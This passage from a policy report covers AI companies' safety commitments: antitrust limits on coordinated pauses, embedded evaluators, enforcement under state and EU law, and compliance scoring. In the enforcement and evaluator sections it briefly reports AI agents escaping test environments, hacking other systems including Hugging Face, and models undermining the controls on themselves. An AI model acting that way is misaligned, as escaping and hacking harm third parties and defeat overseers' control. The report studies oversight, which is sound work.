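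An agreement to pause carries the greatest risk, because its direct purpose is to stop companies from developing or releasing products.

### From individual choice to binding agreement

Felstead examines Alaga and Schuett's versions of coordinated pausing and finds that the antitrust risk grows with the strength of the commitment. Voluntary pausing raises little concern because there is no agreement. A formal pausing agreement could be illegal per se, since the companies promise each other to restrict supply. A pause required by statute would largely avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying a law rather than conspiring.

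The mutual auditor falls between voluntary pausing and a formal agreement. Alaga and Schuett suggest a third party could be "an elegant way" to avoid some antitrust concerns. Felstead agrees that separate contracts with an auditor are easier to defend, but objects that one company's failed test would still hold back another's products.

The Supreme Court's decision in *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939) supports Felstead's caution. A cinema manager had sent eight film distributors the same letter of demands, which named all eight as recipients. The distributors largely complied, and the Court found an illegal agreement among them without direct evidence that they had spoken to each other. An auditor whose contracts all contain the same pause clause could create a similar pattern, especially if each developer signs only because the others have.

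The same reasoning makes conditional promises risky. Anthropic can lawfully state that it expects to pause if its rivals verifiably pause too. If a rival publicly replied that it would pause on those terms, and both companies then paused, a court might treat the exchange as an offer and an acceptance.

### Safety as a defence

Felstead relies on two Supreme Court decisions, and the first is less decisive than the quotation from it suggests. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Court wrote that judges ordinarily condemn limits on output as illegal per se, but it declined to do so in that case because college sports teams have to agree on some rules or there would be no games to sell. It instead weighed the effects of the colleges' joint limits on televised football, and still struck them down. AI companies would struggle to persuade a court to weigh effects for the same reason, since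 they can develop and sell models without any agreement.

*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is a greater obstacle because the Court rejected a public safety defence. An engineers' association had banned competitive bidding, arguing that pressure to cut prices would lead to dangerous work. The Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" and held that, even under the rule of reason, defendants cannot argue that competition itself is harmful.

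AI companies could point to real differences from the engineers' case. The engineers banned bidding on every project, simple or complex, and could only predict that harm would follow, whereas a coordinated pause starts after a particular model has failed a test. Felstead accepts that a court might be more lenient because AI risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside any transaction. But the Court objected to the kind of argument the engineers made, so better evidence of danger doesn't answer its objection. It unanimously took the same position in *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), saying that defendants who want special treatment for their social aims should ask Congress. Felstead's pessimism therefore seems justified, though no court has yet ruled on an AI safety agreement.

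Companies would do better to argue that common safety tests make customers more willing to buy AI products, because that is a benefit to competition. This argument works well for shared testing standards but is much harder to apply to an agreement to stop work.

### The position in Europe

European law is also strict about agreements to slow innovation, but it gives companies more room to justify them. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty expressly covers agreements that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum.

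However, companies can defend any agreement under Article 101 by showing that it meets four conditions. It must improve products or advance technical progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict no more than necessary and leave substantial competition in place. In 1999 the Commission accepted this defence from washing-machine makers who had agreed to stop producing their least efficient models, and it counted the environmental benefits in their favour. A pause on dangerous models resembles that agreement in some ways, but AI companies would be holding back their most capable products rather than their worst. Companies that sell in both the United States and Europe have to satisfy both legal systems, because an American exemption would not protect them in Europe.

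### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his essay on pacing, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs filed in the federal court for Northern California and hope to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, mainly through the essay and the approving replies that Altman, Musk and Hassabis posted the same day. They argue that slower progress would reduce the value of their subscriptions. *Lawsuit Alleges Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made Illegal Agreement* (Eastman, 2026) reports that they also allege the coordination began to form months earlier.

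The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation or for an antitrust exemption. Such an objection would probably fail, because the Supreme Court has long protected companies that lobby together for a law, even one that would reduce competition.

Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the plaintiffs' complaint must contain facts that make an agreement plausible. Similar opinions among four executives, or parallel behaviour alone, are not enough. The quick public replies help the plaintiffs, since *Interstate Circuit* lets a court infer an agreement from an invitation and its acceptance. But the replies did not include a speed limit, a start date or a promise to slow down, and after six days subscribers had little measurable loss. The claim looks weak on the public record, although evidence of private talks could strengthen it. The court does not appear to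 have ruled on it by early December 2026.

A weak case can still discourage cooperation. Felstead had warned in June that the prospect of years of litigation would deter companies even from agreements that a court might eventually allow.

### The dispute over a waiver

Amodei had foreseen the problem and called some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging". Huamani quotes the essay's proposal that the government mediate safety talks between companies "or at least enable" them, by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety requirements but did not believe it needed "to wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" to start giving the public confidence in its work.

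Both of them can be right, because a company can admit outside evaluators, publish test results and strengthen its safeguards on its own, whereas a joint limit on the pace of progress requires an agreement. Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, partly supports Altman's side in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, arguing that existing law leaves more room for collective safety work than the waiver debate suggests.

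Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence legislation earlier in the year, before September. But Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies off the antitrust laws, because they could collude and stifle competition. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for both regulation and an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse".

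A company might sincerely ask for both a waiver and a law, since it may want permission to cooperate while Congress debates. The critics have a stronger case about the waiver's scope. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes companies approaching Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. A waiver that covered only conversations would let companies discuss a dangerous test result, but not agree to stop work because of it. Anyone judging a waiver needs to know which activities it covers, who attends the meetings and when it expires.

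In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, asked its panel of antitrust experts how the law should treat competing AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most of the experts quoted in its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would be useful. The panel includes former enforcers from seven administrations (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2025).

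One expert warned of a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another thought that regulators should not weigh safety against competition at all, partly because of the *Professional Engineers* decision and because they lack the expertise. A third preferred direct regulation of AI. At least one was open to an exemption for explicit coordination. The Chamber published the answers without names, and they are opinions from a selected panel, but they suggest that resistance to a waiver extends beyond the companies' political opponents.

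### The lawful routes compared

| Route | Speed | Strength of the commitment | Protection from antitrust claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate unilateral promises | Days | Weak; each company can withdraw | Strong, if each company really decides alone |
| Standards body | Months to years | Moderate; common tests, usually with voluntary adoption | Moderate, if the procedures are open and fair |
| Advance guidance from regulators | Weeks to months | None by itself, but companies can sign a joint promise with less risk | Partial; private plaintiffs and states can still sue |
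| Government request | Days | Weak; companies can refuse | Little, if the companies then agree among themselves |
| Government order | Days to months, if a law already gives the power | Strong | Strong, within the terms of the order |
| Statutory exemption | Probably years | Potentially strong; companies may sign a binding agreement but don't have to | Strong in the United States |

A standards body could publish common tests and thresholds and let each company decide whether to adopt them. One of the Chamber's experts thought current law might allow this. But courts will check whether the process was fair. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring had packed a fire-safety association's meeting with their own recruits to vote down a rival plastic product, and the Supreme Court refused to shield them from antitrust liability. An AI body would need independent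 experts and members from outside the leading companies. A 2004 law gives some antitrust protection to standards bodies, but not to the companies that take part in them.

Advance guidance is the most practical next step for companies that want to go further. The Justice Department can issue a business review letter, which tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan they have described, and the FTC gives similar advisory opinions. In 2020 both agencies promised answers within seven days for urgent pandemic projects, so they can act quickly when they choose to. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), they are also rewriting their 2000 general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Felstead wants the new version to explain when a pausing arrangement would qualify for the rule of reason. Guidance can't stop a lawsuit like the subscribers',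 but it would make companies more confident about sharing information and setting standards.

Government requests are quick but protect companies less than they might expect. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies accused of propping up petrol prices argued that federal officials had known about and approved their scheme. The Supreme Court held that this informal approval gave them no immunity. When the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, the company could safely agree because it made the decision alone and promised nothing to a rival. If officials had asked five companies to work out a joint delay, the companies would have needed stronger legal protection.

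The Defense Production Act might protect joint commitments from antitrust claims. The act lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives companies that follow them a defence against such claims. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. To use it for AI, the administration would have to find that a threat to national defence justified the agreement, which is unlikely while officials describe the companies' request as "moat-digging".

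A statutory exemption would give a joint pause the most protection from competition law, but it would only permit companies to agree to one. They would still have to negotiate the terms and trust each other to comply, and a developer that preferred to continue could refuse to sign. Felstead prefers a law that requires developers to stop when their models cross specified thresholds. Congress would find such a law at least as hard to pass as an exemption, but no American developer could opt out of it.

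## How compliance is checked and what follows a breach

A company risks little by breaking a promise unless someone is likely to notice and the breach has consequences for the company. Since September 2026, AI companies have done much more to let outsiders check their compliance than to accept penalties for breaches.

### Who can check each promise

The people who might notice a breach differ in how much they see and in how easily the company can get rid of them.

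| Checker | What it sees | Who pays | Who can remove it | Reports to | Promises it can verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company self-report | Everything, though the company chooses what to publish | Company | Company | Public | None by itself |
| Internal audit team | Most internal records | Company | Executives or the board | Board committee | All three, but only for insiders |
| Board committee | What managers and auditors bring to it | Company | Whoever appoints the directors | Full board | All three, second-hand |
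| External auditor | Records within an agreed scope | Usually the company | Company | Board, sometimes the public | Safety spending, and some pauses |
| Embedded evaluator | Training, safeguards and internal discussions | Donors or the company | Company, within its contract | Public, after redactions | Pauses, and parts of the other two |
| Government tester | Models that the company hands over | Taxpayers | Government; the company can also stop supplying models | Ministers, sometimes the public | Information sharing |
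| Whistleblower | One part of the company | Company, as employer | Company, within legal limits | Regulator, board or press | Any of the three, by chance |

Governments can easily check part of the promise to inform them, because the office that receives a model knows what arrived and when. But only someone with access to the company's own test results could tell if the company had left a bad one out of what it sent to CAISI.

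External auditors are well suited to checking a minimum for spending on safety research, because they can compare the share of spending a company publishes with its payrolls and computing logs. They need a fixed definition of safety research and some technical help applying it.

Pauses are harder to check because the checker has to show that something did not happen. To check Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model for capabilities research, an embedded evaluator could search the computing logs for jobs that used the model and ask researchers what they had been doing with it. A government laboratory with a copy of the model could not tell from it whether Anthropic had waited.

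Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues more broadly against testing only the finished model. Some of the worst dangers may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face went wrong much earlier in development, so a test just before launch could not have caught them.

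Companies sometimes report their own breaches, as Anthropic did when it missed a testing deadline by three days. Outsiders can't tell how many breaches go unreported. Unlike outsiders, a board committee can replace managers, but it depends on those managers for much of what it knows.

### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

Under the commitment Amodei made in September 2026, Anthropic's embedded evaluators would report incidents and assess its training processes as well as its finished models. A team from METR had started by 15 October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment, desks in Anthropic's offices and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams.

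春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, an article on a Japanese news site, gives the terms in most detail:

- **Access.** Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture, though staff can share architecture with explicit approval when it matters to a risk. Anthropic encourages employees to tell the evaluators what they would tell a colleague working on alignment.
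- **Secrecy.** The team works under an enforceable contract and stays separate from the rest of METR.
- **Publication.** METR can publish its analysis without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require it to remove information in categories defined in advance, and Anthropic decides whether a passage falls into one of them.
- **Disclosure of limits.** METR can say publicly what access it really had.

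Anthropic divides its evaluators into three levels, and METR is the only one at the highest. At the lowest level, an evaluator sees only the information required for a narrow investigation and can't publish without the company's approval. SecureBio, which reviews the biological and chemical parts of Anthropic's risk reports, may move to wider access after its current review. For an earlier review, it received the unredacted report and 110 pages of extra material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months.

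METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, though it acknowledges using "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models. Anthropic, by contrast, pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its work. Anthropic would prefer a fund with several contributors or government money, as 春夏冬 explains, but neither exists yet. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Accenture is too large to depend on one AI company, although its evaluation team might.

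In its first review, in October, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned Anthropic models had been low in July, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to safeguards or training. It doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a high risk. After reading the private version of the company's report, METR also judged the monitoring to be weaker than the public version suggested.

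Neither this review nor the November assessment of AI-driven research fully tests the new terms. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, though it removed nothing. For the November assessment, METR states that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, whereas the October announcement limited redactions to fixed categories. Anthropic said its redactions removed information that could help other developers move faster. METR responded by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

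Gyges, a newsletter writer, rejects the whole arrangement in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), arguing that METR is too small, that its staff have social ties to the people they assess, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has granted. METR has disclosed such ties and shares a research centre with some AI company staff. An accountant with similar connections would probably have to decline the audit. The team's size matters too. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the staff on the November assessment at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, who held about fifteen interviews. Over eleven weeks, that comes to roughly half a year of one person's work.

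METR has contradicted Anthropic in public, which counts against the charge that it is too friendly to the company. The objection that METR lacks authority is harder to answer, because its disagreement with Anthropic over the early-warning threshold did not oblige the company to do anything. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which might reveal the redacted material.

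Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving a personal view, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not yet make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly prove or disprove. Embedded evaluators, even powerful ones, can therefore check whether a company ran a promised test or closed a training environment with much more confidence than whether its model is safe.

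### The comparison with bank supervisors

Amodei and Anthropic compare embedded evaluators to the examiners whom American regulators station inside the largest banks. The comparison fits because a bank, like an AI company, knows far more than outsiders about the risks it is taking. The public may suffer if the bank fails, so someone who doesn't work for it needs to see the same records.

The comparison with bank examiners fits much less well when it comes to powers. The law requires banks to give examiners access to their records, a bank can't dismiss its examiners, and regulators can order it to stop a dangerous practice. Some of these regulators are funded by fees from banks, but a bank has to pay whether or not it likes their findings. Anthropic's evaluators have none of these protections. They are freer than bank examiners to speak publicly, though, because American law keeps most bank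 examination findings secret.

Bank supervision also shows the limits of access. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The supervisors had seen many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them in time.

### What other signatories have put in place

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover a secure site, disputes, conflicts of interest and waiting periods before publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's part. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access", looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on themselves or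 their successors. They will examine training, evaluations and internal use, and assess whether a monitor could detect the relevant reasoning. Apollo can publicly explain the limits on its work.

Altman had promised access like an employee's, but many safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of that (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators and thinks the pilot plausibly satisfies the 2026 accord, which asks only for an external auditor or evaluator. But he notes that OpenAI cited the accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. His observation illustrates how a company that has made two promises on the same subject can claim success by citing only the weaker one.

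Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia do not appear to have announced embedded evaluators by early December. Musk proposed in September that rivals test each other's models before release, and wanted three or four Chinese companies to join. Rivals have the necessary expertise, but they would gain from failing a competitor's model.

### A standards body for the industry

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that sets rules for stockbrokers. CNN reported on 14 September that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body to test advanced models before deployment. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that the talks began before that month's calls for a slowdown. The companies do not appear to have founded the body by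 early December.

FINRA can fine brokers or expel them, and expulsion is a serious threat because the law requires most firms that sell securities to the American public to belong. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises FINRA. Membership in an AI testing body without a similar law behind it would be voluntary, so a company that failed a test could resign. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", including a duty for companies to fix the problems testers find.

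Even without a law, the body could give every company the same tests, which would make it harder to shop for a lenient evaluator.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators rely on employees to tell them where to look. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company told the Associated Press that an investigation found they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

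The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three also said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what information the researchers passed on and what the rules allowed. A company is entitled to protect its secrets, even from an evaluator. But the effect on other employees may be the same whoever is right. Someone who notices that a promised test never took place now has reason to wonder whether they could be fired for mentioning it to an evaluator.

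California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, gives such employees limited protection. It bars retaliation against staff responsible for assessing or managing serious safety risks if they report a substantial danger or a breach of the law to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It doesn't cover reports to a private evaluator such as METR. An embedded-evaluator agreement should therefore state which subjects employees may discuss with the evaluator, and commit the company to not punishing them for doing so. OpenAI's November protocols include terms on discussions with employees.

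### Consequences under ordinary law

Damage to reputation is the quickest consequence of a breach, and it works partly through hiring. Amodei writes that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is his own account of his company's influence, but competition for researchers is strong enough to make it believable. Pressure through hiring works best for practices that recruits can see. Staff departures after a breach also have limited effect, and those of the Superalignment team's leaders did not save the team.

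Customers could press AI companies to keep their promises, but few can observe a breach that happens during training. A public promise is seldom a contract, because nobody has given the company anything in return. A large customer, such as a bank or government department, could write the promise into its contract by requiring the supplier to follow the supplier's own safety framework, and reserve the right to leave if it doesn't. Usually only the parties to a contract can enforce it, so the public would depend on the customer's willingness to act.

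Consumer-protection law applies to promises a company makes to the public. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company whose statements are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. After accusing Facebook of breaking its privacy promises, the commission imposed an order in 2012 against further deception. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had violated the order. The penalty came only after the order was in place because the commission generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement.

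This law is easier to apply to statements of fact, such as "we tested this model for biological risks", than to promises about the future. A company that sincerely promised to pause and later changed its mind did not necessarily deceive anyone. Lawyers would have to show that the company never intended to keep the promise, or that it kept advertising the promise after dropping it.

Investors can sue over false statements that affect the value of their shares. The risk is greatest in the document a company files before first selling shares to the public, because buyers don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. But companies can defend themselves if their language was vague. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a claim that Hewlett-Packard had misled investors with its code of ethics, which its chief executive had broken. The court reasoned that such codes express aspirations.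 It would probably treat "We take safety seriously" the same way, but not a specific claim such as "we spent 10 per cent of our research computing on safety last year".

### How a statute turns a promise into a duty

SB 53 requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a company promises in its framework to run tests every six months and skips one, the attorney general can ask a court for a penalty. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework. But if the company wrote only that it "may" pause, the attorney general cannot enforce a pause.

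New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish frameworks and report incidents. The news site The Paypers reported in November that the state had opened registration for these developers. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on the makers of the most capable general-purpose models, whether or not they have made voluntary commitments. Signing the accompanying code of practice is one way to show compliance.

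| Law | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Maximum fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

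Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. A company can't cancel a legally required audit because it objects to the auditor's questions, whereas an audit under the 2026 accord covers whatever the company agrees to.

The American fines are small. California's maximum penalty for one violation is less than a day's revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day, and the largest developers have far more revenue than that. In Europe, a company with annual revenue of €50 billion could face a fine of €1.5 billion. The European Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market.

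SB 53's definitions also leave gaps. Most incidents that companies must report involve death, injury or an actual catastrophe, and nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face break-in. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The break-in might qualify, but a company's lawyers could argue either way.

On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, after both disclosed that agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. This would be the first test of enforcement in Europe. Some lawyers argue that the act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the act would not apply to the stage of development at which the summer's incidents happened.

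### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards and that the company endangered the public. As of early December, no court appears to have ruled on these claims.

As reported, the central allegation concerns what OpenAI did rather than a promise it broke. Published commitments could still matter in such a case, because a company that has written that agents need a certain kind of monitoring will find it harder to argue that nobody could have known this. For the same reason, a cautious lawyer might advise a company not to publish such a statement.

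### Proposals in Congress

Anthropic first sought laws requiring openness and later asked for binding limits. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York already require published frameworks, and also asks for regular risk reports and independent evaluation. The proposal includes a rating and assignment system meant to stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. It would also penalise false statements. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the system he wants to aviation regulation, under which the government can ground unsafe aircraft.

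His November essay proposed five principles for legislation, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, summarises:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed organisations test frontier models. The government can block releases, internal use or training if the risk to the public is unacceptable, under a defined procedure that guards against arbitrary decisions.
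3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators with roughly employee-like access.
4. A speed limit prevents AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement.
5. Legislation moderates the pace of progress across the industry.

The first three would make the promise to inform governments legally binding, and the second, fourth and fifth would do the same for the promise to pause. None of the five sets a minimum for safety spending. Amodei argues that the rules must bind everyone because "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public.

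Three major federal proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, according to a December survey in the newsletter Transformer. None is law, and none would override stronger state rules.

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards in its revised form. OpenAI backed the proposal in September, when Politico described it as requiring companies to embed outside evaluators.
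- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before the release of an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, although most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

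Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have gone further, proposing a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI. It has not passed either.

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expected that they would try to regulate AI and that the Trump administration would veto any bill they passed. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might now cooperate. Even a bill that passes early in the year may not bind companies until 2028, so until then most enforcement will probably be under state and European law.

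### Whether legal force weakens promises

If a state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, the company's safest course is to promise less. On 24 February 2026, less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to pause. The timing is consistent with that incentive, but Anthropic gave other reasons, and no public evidence shows that the law influenced the decision. Before the law existed, several frameworks already said only that a company "may" act, so vague wording has other causes.

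OpenAI's 20 per cent computing pledge and Anthropic's original promise to pause are stronger examples for the opposing argument. Neither was legally binding when the company made it. Each company made its promise when keeping it seemed to require little sacrifice, and reconsidered as the sacrifice grew.

SB 53 is probably too weak to show whether penalties make companies keep their commitments or write vaguer ones. If a pause would cost a company $500 million in lost sales, a $1 million fine would equal 0.2 per cent of that loss, which should be too little to affect either how it words its commitments or whether it pauses. The law also lets a company weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The embarrassment of an official finding may matter more than the fine, particularly for a company with public shareholders.

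Legislators can avoid much of the conflict by setting the minimum themselves. If the law specifies the tests, the deadlines and the results that require a pause, a company gains nothing from writing a vague framework, because the legal duty applies anyway. Voluntary promises that go beyond the minimum need gentler treatment, so a company that fell short of one could owe the public a prompt explanation instead of a fine.

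## How well AI companies have kept their promises

Outsiders can judge most of these promises only by what the companies publish, and on that evidence the record is uneven. The most detailed study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), scored the 16 signatories of the 2023 White House commitments on what they had made public by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent.

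### Scores on the White House commitments

The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each based on the commitments' wording. A company got one point for an indicator if its own published documents showed that it had done what the indicator describes, and zero otherwise. Leaks, news reports and outside analysis did not count. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, and the full team of four settled the other 117 by discussion. The team blamed the disagreements partly on ambiguous wording, so the companies may also have struggled to tell what they had promised.

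OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. These totals combine indicators on which scores differed widely.

| Indicator | Companies that earned the point, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Reporting what a model can do | 16 |
| Advancing AI safety research | 12 |
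| Sharing non-public information with other companies | 9 |
| Belonging to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |
| Sharing non-public information with governments | 2 |
| Testing for all the listed risks | 2 |
| Empowering trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Helping citizens understand AI | 0 |

Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with governments, because both had signed agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. All 16 companies belonged to the institute's consortium, but the researchers found no evidence that members shared non-public information with the government through it. The researchers also gave companies no credit for testifying to Congress or selling AI to government agencies.

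The standard for safety research was much lower because the promise was so vague. The researchers accepted any constructive step that met a minimum standard, and they did not measure spending. A company with one modest research programme could earn the same point as one with hundreds of safety researchers. The 12 points show that most signatories do some safety research, but not whether any of them does enough.

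Of the eight commitments, companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. The average score is 17 per cent in the paper's summary but 22.9 per cent in its results section. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which has no points in the summary but all three points in the detailed table. Both averages are low for a commitment that companies have strong commercial reasons to keep.

Some of the high scores are weak evidence that companies kept their promises. The average for watermarking was 92 per cent, but companies that make no audio or images automatically received all four points available. Anthropic received its four points this way, and Apple earned the same number in the whole study.

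### What a zero or a one can show

A zero can mean that a company broke its promise, or that it kept the promise and published nothing about it. Only the commitment on public reports required companies to publish anything. A company also has good reasons not to describe how it guards its model weights, and it may need a government's permission to disclose what they shared. Google got a zero for sharing with governments, although Politico had reported in April 2024 that Google gave Britain's AI Safety Institute something close to a pre-release test. Adobe got a zero for internal red-teaming because it disclosed that it tested its image generator but not which risks the tests covered.

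Companies' silence about their work probably doesn't explain all the low scores. In July 2024 Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six answered. According to Wang and colleagues, she found progress on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research but less on information sharing and reporting of faults by outsiders. Even though these companies could describe their own efforts, the weak areas were largely the same as in the scores.

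A score of one on an indicator doesn't show that the company acted because of its promise. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they also do to advertise those models. Anthropic was founded to do safety research and would have earned the point for it without signing anything. Nobody scored the companies on the same indicators before July 2023, so there is no baseline for measuring a change.

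The scoring could also be generous, because the researchers gave credit for a helpful step even when the company was doing something else that worked against it. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety groups, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also recommend suiting commitments to each company's business, since a promise to guard model weights makes little sense for a company that trains no models. Finally, they want companies to show their compliance publicly, for example by reporting what they changed in the six months after signing. This last proposal would help with both problems, because a company that reported nothing would be counted as failing, and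 those that did report would have to identify which of their practices were new.

### Compliance with the Seoul commitments

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is easier to check, because it had a deadline and anyone can see whether a company has published one. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the 16 original signatories when the deadline passed on 10 February 2025. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, summarises the results as six companies fully meeting the commitments, four partly meeting them and six falling short. The Midas Project gave its highest grade, a B-, to Anthropic and an F to the companies that did worst. These grades are the judgement of one critical group.

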